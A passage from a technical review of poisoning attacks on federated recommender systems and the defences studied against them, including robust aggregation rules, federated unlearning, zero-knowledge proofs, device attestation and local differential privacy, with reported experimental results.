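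The sum protects people less well on obscure items, because it may contain only one person's row. If clients draw one unchosen item for each chosen one, a round with 5% of Steam-200K's clients produces an average of about one row for a game that nobody owns, and more than a third of such games receive exactly one. With four draws for each chosen item, the average is between four and five rows, and only about 5% of such games receive exactly one. When a game receives one row, the server sees that row but doesn't know whose it is. In plain matrix factorisation without noise, all of one person's rows lie along the same line, so the server might be able to match them up. The server would also see a crafted row that arrived alone, without knowing who sent it.

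A dishonest server can also get around secure aggregation. Pham and colleagues describe how, in search ranking, it can send altered features that force every update except the target's to zero, so the sum is the target's update. Without noise, this gave an AUC of 1.00 even with 1,000 participants. When every participant added noise, at a privacy budget of 700, the AUC for a linear model fell to 0.54. The server can also surround one real user with fake clients that send zeros. Secure aggregation therefore reliably prevents inspection only by operators that follow the protocol, and those are the operators one would want to look for poisoners.

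*FastPFRec* moves the screening of uploads from the server to intermediaries called trusted nodes. Clients send their noisy parameters to these nodes, which check them for outliers against the current shared model and pass on only an average. This prevents the server from tracing an upload to a person, but users have to trust the nodes, and the nodes still have to distinguish attacks from ordinary variation among honest clients.

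### Undoing an attack

Even if the operator could identify the malicious clients, excluding them from future rounds would leave their past updates in the item vectors. Subtracting those updates isn't enough, because honest clients computed their own later updates from the poisoned vectors. Retraining from scratch would work, but every honest client would have to repeat all its training.

Federated unlearning tries to reach a similar result with less work. *Federated Unlearning for On-Device Recommendation* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called FRU that works like the rollback log of a database. Each phone keeps a record of its own past updates, which the system uses to recover after an attack.

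1. The server returns the item vectors to their state before the first malicious client joined.
2. It replays the rounds in order with the same clients, minus the malicious ones. In each round, every phone does about a tenth of its original training, starting from the cleaned vectors.
3. The server combines the phones' new updates into $\widehat{\Delta V}$ and their stored ones into $\Delta V_{\text{old}}$. It then moves the item vectors by

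$$\lVert \Delta V_{\text{old}} \rVert \, \frac{\widehat{\Delta V}}{\lVert \widehat{\Delta V} \rVert}$$

The short training run gives a direction free of the attackers' influence, and the log gives the distance to move. In the experiments, this method was about seven times as fast as retraining.

To save space, a phone stores only the half of its rows that changed most and trains on fewer unchosen items. An average Steam-200K client takes part in 20 of 200 rounds and stores about 900 rows, equivalent to 17.5% of one copy of the item table. At four bytes per number, these rows take up roughly 230 kilobytes.

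The table shows HR@10 after 20% of the clients attacked by reversing their gradients, rescaling them and adding noise. "Attackers' updates removed" means the server added up the honest clients' old updates without correcting them.

| Recommender and dataset | Attacked | Attackers' updates removed | Retrained | FRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, MovieLens-100K | 49.0% | 45.3% | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| NCF, Steam-200K | 76.3% | 49.3% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
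| LightGCN, MovieLens-100K | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| LightGCN, Steam-200K | 86.5% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 93.8% |

With NCF, simply removing the attackers' updates left the recommender less accurate than the attack had. FRU was more accurate than retraining in every row. Retraining without the attackers already removes all of their influence, so FRU's extra accuracy must come from something else.

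The test also provides little evidence about promotion attacks, which may barely affect accuracy. Nobody measured whether a promoted item would drop out of people's lists. The stored distances might even preserve a trace of such an attack, because honest phones send longer rows against an item whose score is too high.

FRU also needs the same phones to take part in the replay, and on a live service some of their owners will have deleted the app. It could in principle work with secure aggregation, since the server uses only combined updates. But someone still has to identify which clients to leave out, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates that could help identify them.

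Work from 2026 reduces or moves the storage. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026), which deals with federated learning in general, the server keeps every client's past updates. Once the server has detected the attackers, it averages their recent updates, on the assumption that attackers push in a consistent direction. It then refines the average using a small dataset of its own and subtracts the result from the model. A recommender using this method would have to store the kind of records from which Chai and colleagues recovered people's ratings.

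*Federated Learning and Unlearning for Recommendation with Personalized Data Sharing* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FedShare, a system that avoids update logs. Users can share some of their interactions with the server and withdraw them later. The server keeps a few old copies of the item vectors. When someone withdraws data, the server uses those copies to work out what the withdrawn interactions contributed, then trains the current vectors away from that and towards a version based on the remaining data. This could remove fake interactions that an attacker had shared, but it offers no obvious way to remove a crafted update, because that update was not produced from shared interactions.

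An unlearning system also gives attackers a new way to attack. *FedMUA* (2025) studies malicious clients that attack by sending requests to be forgotten. Its proposed defence relies on malicious clients' updates usually being larger than honest ones, and the server can compare their sizes only if it sees each update individually.

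## Filtering and limiting client updates

A federated server can't check the interactions behind an update, but it can choose how to combine the numbers it receives. It can scale down large updates, discard unusual ones, or replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values can't move much. Researchers developed the standard rules for models in which every client updates every parameter. In recommenders, each client updates only some of the parameters, and the rules give the least protection to obscure items.

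### Four standard rules

Suppose $n$ clients send updates $\mathbf{g}_1, \dots, \mathbf{g}_n$ for the same parameters, and $f$ of these clients are malicious.

Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit $\rho$ without changing its direction:

$$\mathbf{g}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{g}_i \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{\rho}{\lVert \mathbf{g}_i \rVert}\Big)$$

The malicious clients can then add at most $f\rho$ to the sum, a limit proportional to their number. Yuan and colleagues, who designed the PSMU attack, point out that an attacker can get around this by using more clients. Clipping has no threshold below which it guarantees safety.

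The coordinate-wise median sorts the $n$ values for each number in the update and takes the middle one. If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the result lies within the range of the honest values.

The trimmed mean also works on one number at a time. It drops the $q$ largest and $q$ smallest values and averages the rest. If $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value, the result is

$$\frac{1}{n-2q}\sum_{i=q+1}^{n-q} x_{(i)}$$

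This rule keeps the result within the range of the honest clients' values if $f \le q$. In principle, it can tolerate almost half of the clients being malicious, but only if the server trims almost half of the values from each end. If the operator expects 5% of clients to be malicious and sets the server to trim 5% from each end, the guarantee no longer holds when 10% are malicious.

Krum uses a single client's update and ignores the others. It scores each update by its distance from its neighbours,

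$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \mathbf{g}_i - \mathbf{g}_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\mathbf{g}_i$, and picks the update with the lowest score. The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues proved for Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so slightly fewer than half of the clients may be malicious. The server also has to guess $f$ in advance.

An aggregation rule's breakdown point is the share of malicious clients at which its guarantee ends. The median's breakdown point is 50%, so an attacker with 5% of an image classifier's clients is far below it.

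### How 1% of clients can become a majority

If eight people own a game in Steam-200K, around 22 other clients draw it as an unchosen item, so about 30 of the 3,753 clients send a row for it. If the server applies a rule to the whole table at once, the zeros from all the other clients make the median zero, as explained earlier. A trimmed mean is also zero, because dropping 5% from each end removes 187 values on each side, which is enough to remove every real one.

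When the server aggregates updates separately for each item, as Zhang and colleagues do in their work on sparse aggregation, it can learn a vector for a game that only about 30 honest clients update, but the game's protection from poisoning then depends on those clients. Suppose 40 fake clients, about 1% of all clients, send the value 1 for one number in the game's vector, while the honest values lie between −0.3 and 0.2. The median of the 70 values is 1. Krum also picks a fake update, because each one is identical to 39 others. A plain average would give between 0.44 and 0.66, so the median is closer to the attackers' value than the average is.

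The paper on the PIECK attack gives a formula for this effect. If a share $\tilde{p}$ of all clients is malicious and sends rows for item $j$, and an honest client trains on the item with probability $p_j$, then Zhang and colleagues expect the malicious share of the item's rows to be

$$\frac{\tilde{p}}{\tilde{p} + (1-\tilde{p})\,p_j}$$

In the example, $\tilde{p}$ is 1.05% and $p_j$ is 0.8%, which gives 57%.

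The work on sparse aggregation formalizes the same idea in two propositions. Proposition 1 covers the plain average, which a single malicious client can cancel for every item.

Proposition 2 concerns robust rules with a breakdown point $\alpha$. If an item has $d$ honest rows and all $f$ malicious clients target it, the rule fails when

$$\frac{f}{d+f} > \alpha, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad d < \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} f$$

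With the power law $p(x) = Cx^{-\beta}$ for the number of interactions, the share of items an attacker can break is at least

$$1 - \frac{C}{\beta-1}\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} f\Big)^{1-\beta}$$

For the median, $\alpha$ is one half and the condition is $d < f$. When 5% of Steam-200K's clients are malicious, each item can receive up to 197 malicious rows. Since 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions, the median's guarantee fails for nearly the whole catalogue. Including the roughly 22 clients that draw a game as unchosen only lowers the threshold from 197 interactions to about 175. A trimmed mean that drops 5% from each end is more fragile. Two malicious clients can exceed its limit on any item with fewer than 38 honest rows, because one of them may survive the trimming and shift the average to any value.

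The median can also be a poor estimate before it reaches its breakdown point. If 25 fake clients send a value above all 30 honest ones, the median is the third-largest honest value. The attacker can move the median close to the edge of the honest range, but not outside it.

In small training rounds, malicious updates for an item can also outnumber honest ones by chance. Suppose 60 honest and 40 malicious clients train on an item, and each round includes a random 5% of all clients. On average, three honest rows and two malicious ones arrive for that item, but the malicious rows outnumber the honest ones in about a quarter of rounds. If only one row arrives, the average, the median and the trimmed mean all return it unchanged.

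### The sparse-aggregation attack

Zhang and colleagues built an untargeted attack that exploits this weakness. In its strongest version, the attacker knows every honest row. The malicious clients add up the honest rows for each item, reverse the sign, and divide the result equally among themselves. In a weaker version, the attacker knows nothing about the honest rows, and all the malicious clients send the same random noise.

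The table shows accuracy (HR@10) under the strongest version of the attack. The server applies each rule item by item. The researchers rank each user's hidden item against only 100 others, so random guessing would score about 10%. They report losses relative to each rule's own accuracy without an attack. The "no attack" figures for the four robust rules are approximate because they are calculated from those losses.

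| Rule | Steam-200K, no attack | 1% malicious | 5% malicious | MovieLens-1M, no attack | 1% malicious | 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 69% | 13% | 13% | 46% | 21% | 14% |
| Norm clipping | 69% | 13% | 13% | 46% | 45% | 21% |
| Median | 51% | 23% | 6% | 46% | 44% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 70% | 25% | 6% | 46% | 42% | 9% |
| Krum | 47% | 21% | 6% | 37% | 36% | 9% |

On Steam, 37 malicious clients (1%) were enough to ruin the recommender under every rule. On MovieLens-1M, which has many more interactions per item, the robust rules withstood a 1% attack. At 5%, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum did worse than a plain average on both datasets. With a plain average, the malicious rows cancel the honest ones and the model stays almost untrained. The other three rules can let the malicious rows through, which trains the model in the wrong direction until it ranks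 items worse than chance.

The median and Krum also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. On Steam, they lower HR@10 from 69% to about 51% and 47%, respectively, which are larger losses than many attacks cause.

An attacker can lower accuracy without knowing the honest rows. When 10% of clients were malicious and sent random noise, HR@10 under the median fell to 5% on MovieLens-1M and 9% on Steam. With clipping, HR@10 stayed at 33% on MovieLens-1M, because clipping shortens the long noise rows, but fell to 6% on Steam.

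The attack also works when each malicious client poisons no more items than the most active honest client trains on. With median aggregation and 5% malicious clients that knew the honest clients' rows, HR@10 on Steam was again about 5%. Counting the rows in each client's update would therefore not stop the attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks that leave the gradient computation intact, with 3% malicious clients and a plain average. On Steam, flipped labels and *FedAttack* both lowered HR@10 from 69% to 64%, while random noise lowered it to 3%. Much of this difference probably comes from vector length. A noise row of 32 numbers with a standard deviation of 1 typically has a length of 5.7, whereas the honest item vectors typically start at about 0.06.

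The robust rules do help when there are few attackers. On MovieLens-100K, one malicious client that knew the honest rows reduced HR@10 from 41% to 10% under a plain average, but only from 38.5% to 38.2% under the median. With 29 malicious clients (3%), HR@10 under the median fell to 27%, and with 49 (5%) it fell to 7%.

### Do the standard rules stop promotion?

A promotion attack needs to succeed on only one item. The PIECK experiments test six standard defences on MovieLens-100K, with 5% of clients malicious. The table covers matrix factorisation and both versions of PIECK. One version moves the target item towards popular items, and the other uses popular items' vectors in place of the hidden user vectors. Multi-Krum removes the least similar updates and averages the rest, while Bulyan applies a trimmed mean to the updates that Multi-Krum selects.

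| Defence | ER@10, towards popular items | ER@10, popular items as users | HR@10 under the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 93.4% | 57.7% |
| Norm clipping | 0% | 0.1% | 55.3% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |
| Krum | 0% | 0% | 51.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.8% | 48.5% | 55.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 79.0% | 59.2% | 55.7% |
| Bulyan | 49.4% | 79.0% | 55.3% |

Three of the six defences in Zhang and colleagues' table stop PIECK, although the researchers argue that existing defences can't because malicious rows dominate the updates for an obscure item. The density of MovieLens-100K can explain this result. About 59 honest clients draw an obscure film as an unchosen item, and about 50 malicious clients also send rows for it, so the attackers hold 46% of the film's rows, just short of a majority. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum fail because the researchers set the number of updates they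 discard based on the attackers' 5% share of all clients. On a sparser dataset such as Steam-200K, the same share of malicious clients would hold a large majority of the rows for most items.

When a neural network computed the scores, all six defences failed and the system recommended the target item to every user. Zhang and colleagues think the trainable network makes these recommenders easier to poison.

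The robust rules reduce accuracy by very different amounts across studies. The median lowered HR@10 by about three percentage points for PIECK's matrix factorisation model. *Robust Federated Contrastive Recommender System against Model Poisoning Attack* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured recall, the share of each user's held-out items that appear in the top 20. On four datasets, the median reduced recall by 36% to 42%, a version of Krum by 34% to 40%, and a trimmed mean by 2% to 12%. Because honest clients' tastes differ, a rule that keeps only the middle value or a single row discards useful information.

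Yin and colleagues found that PoisonFRS, using one fake client on the Steam dataset, got the target item into 98% of users' top-five lists whether the server used the median, the trimmed mean, Krum or clipping. The median result is harder to explain, because if 22 honest clients send rows for the target, a single fake row shouldn't be able to move the median outside the range of the honest values.

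Small rounds could account for the Steam result. If each round included 5% of the clients, an obscure game would receive no honest row in about a third of rounds. The fake client would take part in about 12 of the attack's 250 rounds, and in about four of those it would send the only row for the game, so the median would return that row unchanged. But on MovieLens-10M, where about 940 honest clients should draw an obscure film, 35 fake users still reached 99% of users under the median. Either the rounds were very small or far fewer honest clients trained on the target than uniform sampling implies. The results show how much a rule's protection depends on how many rows an item receives in each round, which depends on how the operator selects clients.

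The clipping result is less surprising because the limit was loose. Yin and colleagues set it to 3, but their honest clients multiply their gradients by 0.05 before uploading, so clipping would affect an honest gradient only if its original length exceeded 60. A malicious client could therefore send much longer updates than most honest clients and stay within the limit.

Qin, Luo and Chu proposed a hybrid defence based on the geometric median alongside their DARTS attack on sequential recommenders. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

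$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{z}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{g}_i \rVert$$

The geometric median treats each update as a whole, unlike the coordinate-wise median, but has the same breakdown point. If 40 of 70 rows are identical fakes, moving $\mathbf{z}$ a small distance away from them adds 40 times that distance to the total and reduces the total for the other rows by at most 30 times that distance, so the minimum is at the fake rows. The geometric median should protect a sequential recommender's shared network better, because every client updates the network and 1% of the clients still send only 1% of the updates. DARTS also changes the target's own vector, which does not have this protection.

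### HiCS: a store of past gradients

Yuan and colleagues designed HiCS (hierarchical gradient clipping with sparsified updating) for federated recommenders. The server uses it in each round to limit how far an item's embedding can move, however many clients send updates for it.

1. It clips each client's update to a maximum length, 1 in the experiments.
2. It adds the clipped updates to a store with one row per item.
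3. It takes the longest rows out of the store, 10% of them in the experiments, and leaves the others to accumulate.
4. It shortens any of these released rows that is longer than their average length, then uses them to update the item vectors.

Suppose ten malicious clients each send a row of length 50 for the target. The first clip cuts each row to length 1, so their total length is 10. If the server releases this row with 99 others of length 1, the average length is 1.09. The second clip uses that average as its limit, so the target moves only slightly further than the other items. Both clips are necessary. Without the first, the target's row would have a length of 500, which would raise the average, and therefore the limit, to about 6.

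In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the first clip alone failed once 1% of clients were malicious, and PSMU then reached every user. Adding the store didn't change this. On two datasets and two kinds of recommender, only the full method kept exposure at zero, even with 10% malicious clients, and it had little effect on accuracy. In their 2024 tests, HiCS lowered recall by 1% to 8% and again blocked PSMU and A-hum in most cases.

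Yin and colleagues then tested HiCS against attacks on matrix factorisation. The table gives ER@5.

| Attack, dataset and share of fake users | Plain average | HiCS |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonFRS, Steam-200K, 0.03% | 98% | 98% |
| PoisonFRS, Yelp, 0.03% | 72% | 70% |
| PoisonFRS, MovieLens-10M, 0.03% | 99% | 38% |
| PoisonFRS, MovieLens-10M, 0.05% | 100% | 99% |
| FedRecAttack, Steam-200K, 0.1% | 91% | 28% |
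| FedRecAttack, Steam-200K, 0.5% | 89% | 93% |
| FedRecAttack, Yelp, 0.1% | 22% | 57% |

HiCS weakened some attacks that used very few fake users, but PoisonFRS still succeeded in nearly every case. HiCS limits the distance an item moves each time the server releases its row, but PoisonFRS pulls the target towards the same point for 250 rounds, so small steps can add up to a large movement. By contrast, the PSMU attack in the original tests ran for only about a dozen epochs. A limit on an item's total movement over many rounds might work better, but it would slow down items that are genuinely becoming popular.

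### Changing what honest clients learn

Another approach is to make the item vectors less useful to attackers. Zhang and colleagues propose this as a defence against PIECK. Each honest client finds the popular items in the same way a PIECK attacker does, by measuring which vectors move most. It then trains with the loss

$$L_{\text{def}} = L - a\,R_1 - b\,R_2$$

where $L$ is the usual loss and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of two extra terms, or regularisers. $R_1$ is a weighted average of the cosine similarity between popular items and the other items the client trains on. Training increases this similarity, so popular items become harder to tell apart from the rest. $R_2$ measures how much the user's vector differs from those of popular items. Training increases this difference, so popular items become poor stand-ins for users.

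On MovieLens-100K with 5% malicious clients and matrix factorisation, the two terms together reduced ER@10 from 87.5% to 1.3% for the version of PIECK that imitates popular items, and from 93.4% to zero for the other version. HR@10 fell by one to two percentage points. With only $R_1$, ER@10 was still 26% for the first version, and with only $R_2$, it was 49% for the first and 69% for the second.

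The defence also worked with a neural recommender, where all six standard rules had failed. It reduced exposure from 100% to zero, while HR@10 fell from 45.4% to 43.7%. It adds about half a second per round for matrix factorisation and a little over a second for the neural model.

The defence protected longer lists less well. The version of the attack that imitates popular items reached 7% of users' top-20 lists, compared with 0.5% of top-five lists. With BPR as the training loss, accuracy fell by three to four points.

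These regularisers do not limit the length of a malicious row. If recommendations stay accurate, popular items must still score highly for many users. An attacker who can identify a few of those items could average their vectors and multiply the result by ten, as PoisonFRS does. Making popular items resemble others may make them harder to identify, but an attacker could still find them on bestseller lists.

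Yu and colleagues proposed UNION as a defence against their own ClusterAttack, which pulls item vectors into tight clusters. Honest clients add a contrastive task to their training, which pulls vectors for related things together and pushes others apart. In UNION, this task spreads the item vectors out evenly. The server then checks how evenly spread the item vectors would be after each client's update, and rejects updates that would bunch them together.

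Spreading out the item vectors may help against ClusterAttack but appears to make promotion easier. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues found that A-hum succeeded faster on recommenders trained with two other contrastive methods than on the original recommender. They also added a penalty that spreads item vectors directly, and as they varied its strength, the target's exposure was higher when the vectors were more evenly spread. Popular items lie close together in an ordinary recommender, so an attacker has to move the target to a particular region. This is unnecessary when popular items are spread out, because the target always has one nearby.

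UNION's server-side filter might catch some promotion attacks, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test it against A-hum. They found that UNION lowered recall by 25% on MovieLens-1M, barely changed it on two other datasets, and raised it by 7% on Amazon videos.

Their own method keeps contrastive training but adds a correction on the server. The server creates artificial users from popular items and sends their vectors to real clients, which learn to distinguish their own user's vector from them. After every epoch, the server also adjusts the item vectors to reduce

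$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{i \in H} \ln \sum_{j \in S} \exp\!\Big(\frac{\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j) - 1}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $H$ contains the popular items, $S$ is a sample of the others, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest pairs count. This pushes popular items away from ordinary ones, so a target has further to travel.

When 0.1% of clients were malicious, the correction kept exposure at zero in most tests against PSMU and A-hum, about as well as HiCS did. Yuan and colleagues say it also improves recommendations. Adding it to their contrastive method raised recall by 4% and 6% on two datasets but lowered it by 1% and 6% on the other two. A measure that gives more credit for placing the right items near the top improved on all four.

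The PIECK defence makes popular and ordinary items more alike, while the robust contrastive method makes them less alike, yet both stopped A-hum on neural recommenders. At least one may therefore work for a different reason than its designers give, such as disrupting the particular way A-hum exploits the network. Neither set of experiments includes PoisonFRS or an attacker who adapts to the defence.

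### Fake data and encrypted sums

The standard rules do not test whether a row came from real interactions. A fake user who runs the normal software sends rows of ordinary length, so clipping rarely changes them. Taking the median can suppress these rows when they are a minority of those sent for an item, but it amplifies them when they are a majority.

Yin and colleagues tested the rules against fake profiles made of popular items, with 0.5% fake users. The table shows the results and what the server must receive to apply each rule, which matters because secure aggregation reveals only sums.

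| Rule | What the server needs | ER@5, Steam-200K | ER@5, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Each item's total and number of rows | 3% | 2% |
| Norm clipping | The length of each update | 1% | 2% |
| Median | Every client's values | 3% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | Every client's values | 6% | 0% |
| Krum | The distances between updates | 6% | 6% |
| HiCS | The length of each update, then only the sum | 3% | 2% |

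No rule reduced exposure consistently, and Krum increased it on both datasets. On Yelp, fake users outnumbered honest clients by about 73 to 22 on an obscure item, so a majority-based rule would probably favour the fake users. However, the differences are only a few percentage points and could partly be noise.

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum, the geometric median and UNION's filter all compare individual updates, so a server can't apply them directly to an encrypted sum. Phones could clip their own updates, but a malicious client would skip this step unless the server could verify the result. The server could run HiCS's store and second clip on the sum, but without a verified first clip an attacker could inflate the average that sets the limit.

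PIECK's regularisers run on honest clients and need nothing new from the server, so they work with secure aggregation. The robust contrastive method also does if the server can read the combined item vectors and identify which items are popular. Its correction doesn't depend on how the vectors reached their positions, so it might also hinder fake profiles that pull a target item towards popular ones. Yuan and colleagues tested it only against crafted updates.

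## Making clients prove their work, or send less

When an encrypted sum hides individual updates, the server can't clip them, and an attacker won't clip their own. Several systems therefore make each phone prove that its hidden update is small enough. Others check that the phone ran the agreed training program, or replace updates with messages that an attacker has fewer ways to manipulate. These methods are meant to limit a model poisoner to what a data poisoner could do. None of them can verify that the interactions on a phone are real.

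### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *VFEFL* (2025) lists the standard requirements: a true statement passes, a false one has a negligible chance of passing, and the verifier learns nothing about the secret.

*RoFL* (2021) uses such proofs to limit the length of updates that the server can't see. For each number $w$ in its update, the client picks a random number $r$ and sends a commitment

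$$C = g^{w} h^{r}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly work out the exponents. The commitment hides $w$, but the client can't later claim a different value. Multiplying commitments adds the hidden numbers. In the earlier example, the first numbers in Ana's and Ben's rows for film A were −1 and 0.4. Scaled to whole numbers, these are −10 and 4, and the product of the two commitments is a commitment to −6. The server can compare this with the total it decrypts, so a phone can't prove a limit for one update and submit another.

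The phone must also prove that each hidden number is within the limit. It can do this by shifting the number so that it isn't negative, writing it in binary, and proving that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits make up the committed number. With ten digits, the shifted number must be below 1,024. RoFL uses compact proofs called Bulletproofs. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), the size of a proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, but the time to produce and check it grows in direct proportion to that number.

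*EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any check on an update, not just a length limit, and drops failing updates from the sum. Each client splits its update into shares that individually reveal nothing about it. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, it trained a digit classifier to normal accuracy in 2.4 seconds per round. Larger models take far longer. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) compares EIFFeL with *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), in which clients prove that their updates are within a length limit.

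| Numbers in the update | EIFFeL, client time | EIFFeL, data per client | ACORN, client time | ACORN, server time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 s | 125 MB | 2.6 s | 59 s |
| 10,000 | 161 s | 1,250 MB | 25 s | 523 s |
| 100,000 | 1,536 s | 12,500 MB | 261 s | 5,091 s |
| 1,000,000 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |

Bell and colleagues report that their own system does much better, taking under 80 seconds of client time for 250,000 numbers. Differences in hardware, software or the type of limit could explain the gap.

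These proofs are slow for recommenders. An average client trains on a small part of the catalogue, but it has to commit to a row for every item to hide which part. With 32 numbers per vector, the Steam-200K table has 164,288 numbers, and the proof would take a phone about 53 seconds at the faster rate and seven minutes at the slower one. With a million items, it would take nearly three hours per round even at the faster rate. If clients revealed which 60 rows they were sending, the proof would cover only 1,920 numbers and take a few seconds, but the server would learn which items they had trained on.

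In *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024), clients split their vectors between several servers, and checking the Euclidean length adds a few percent to the data sent. Earlier methods sent 16 to 32 times as much. The vectors stay private only if the servers don't pool their shares.

If a protocol stops when a proof fails, one malicious client can block every round. *Armadillo* (2025) guarantees that the server still obtains the sum of the valid updates, as long as the share of malicious clients stays below a set limit. It needs a constant number of message exchanges, whereas the version of ACORN with the same guarantee needs more as the number of clients grows.

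Proofs can also cover the server's work. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), anyone can check that the released model is the correctly rounded average of the selected updates. An optional extension proves that every accepted update met the limits. The paper claims privacy against outside observers and other clients who can't open the commitments.

### What a length limit leaves open

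These proofs let the server enforce clipping on updates it can't see, so they share clipping's weaknesses. FedRecAttack, for example, succeeded with every row capped at length 1.

It also matters whether the server limits each row or only the whole update. Suppose honest clients send 60 rows of length 1, so the whole update has length √60, or about 7.7. If the server limits only the whole update, a malicious client can put all 7.7 into the target's row. A limit on each row would prevent this. EIFFeL's general checks could enforce such a limit, and could even test whether all the rows are multiples of one vector, as an honest client's are in plain matrix factorisation. But EIFFeL needs 12.5 gigabytes per client for 100,000 numbers, so few phone owners would take part.

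*SLVR* (2025) adds an accuracy test. Several parties jointly check each client's update without seeing it. They compare the update's length with a multiple of the median length, then measure how the update changes the model's accuracy on other clients' private validation data. This could catch an attempt to degrade the recommender, but it would probably miss a promotion attack like FedRecAttack, which barely changes accuracy.

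### Proving that the client trained honestly

A stronger proof would show that the client computed its update by the prescribed procedure, but existing systems prove something easier. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), a client proves that the shared model's loss on its private data is below a threshold. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), a client proves how well its locally trained model performs, and the server requests the model only if the result is good enough. The server has little work to do because the type of proof used there stays the same size and takes the same work to check however much data it covers, but the phone still has to produce the proof.

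A client with fake data can pass both tests. It measures performance on data it chooses, so it can invent interactions that suit the poisoned model.

Even in matrix factorisation, a proof of training needs careful design. A client that invents its user vector in every round can still prove that "some interactions and some user vector produce this update", and it can do much of what a capped crafted row does. To prevent this, the client would have to commit to its interactions before training starts, derive its starting vector and unchosen items from a random seed that the server helps to choose, and prove that each later vector follows from the one before. That would stop *FedAttack*, in which clients pick new false pairs every round. But users keep watching new films, so the system has to accept new interactions during training, and an attacker can add false ones in the same way.

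Device attestation puts less load on the phone. A chip in the phone uses a secret key installed by the manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the phone's software. The server accepts updates only if the fingerprint matches the official app. Trusted hardware also runs the training in a protected part of the processor, where the phone's owner can't alter the program or its result. The phone trains at close to its usual speed and sends only a short signature in addition to the update.

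Attestation's guarantee depends on the manufacturer and on nobody extracting a key, since a computer with a stolen key could pose as a genuine phone. Attestation also shuts out people with old or modified phones. The protected program receives its interactions from outside, so they can be false even if the program is genuine. If a script taps the screen, or the attacker pays someone to watch a film's trailer, the official app correctly computes an update from those false interactions and the chip signs it.

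Writing about data poisoning in general, Farhadkhani and colleagues note that an attacker can hand over the entire fake dataset, prove that every computation on it was correct, and still claim that the data is sincere. Where there is no right answer, as with tastes, rejecting the data as an outlier may mean rejecting a minority's views.

### A measured gap: local differential privacy

Surveys that use local differential privacy show more clearly than recommenders how much an attacker loses by having to follow the protocol. Each phone randomises its answer before sending it, so the collector can estimate totals without learning any one person's answer. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of randomness. Changing the true answer can change the probability of any message by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential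 Privacy Protocols*, mention that Google has used the technique to collect Chrome users' homepages and Apple to find popular emojis.

In the simplest protocol, with $d$ possible answers, a phone sends the true one with probability $p$ and each of the others with probability $q$:

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{d-1+e^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{d-1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

If a share $s$ of the messages name an item, the collector estimates that $(s-q)/(p-q)$ of the users have it. With 102 possible answers and $\varepsilon = 1$, $p$ is 2.6% and $q$ is just under 1%. Dividing by this small difference makes each message count about 60 times. A fake user who lies but lets the phone randomise the lie adds, on average, one person to the estimate for the target item, while one who skips the randomisation and sends the target item directly adds about 60.

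Cao and colleagues tested this on US census data with 389,894 users and 102 cities. The table shows how many percentage points the estimated combined share of ten target cities rose when 5% of users were fake. The first column of results was calculated from their formula, and the others were measured. Unary encoding and local hashing are more elaborate protocols.

| Protocol | False answer, normal randomisation | Crafted message | Crafted message, normalised estimates |
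|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | At most 5 | 272 | 43 |
| Unary encoding | At most 5 | 158 | 46 |
| Local hashing | At most 5 | 118 | 43 |

Shares above 100% are impossible, so a collector would notice that the raw results are wrong. Normalising the estimates so that none is negative and they add up to 100% removes most of the gain, but crafted messages are still more than eight times as effective as false answers.

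The difference is greater when the collector wants only a list of the most common items, which is closer to a recommender's top $K$. When 5% of users were fake and sent crafted messages, they put all ten targets into the top 20. When fake users gave false answers but randomised them normally, they got none of the targets onto the list, even at 10% of users.

Stronger privacy widens the gap between crafting messages and lying. By the formula for randomised response, the crafted messages in the census test would gain about 8 points at $\varepsilon = 5$ and over 4,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, compared with 5 points from lying. But weakening privacy doesn't protect against every attack. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) describes attacks on estimates of means and variances that work better when $\varepsilon$ is large.

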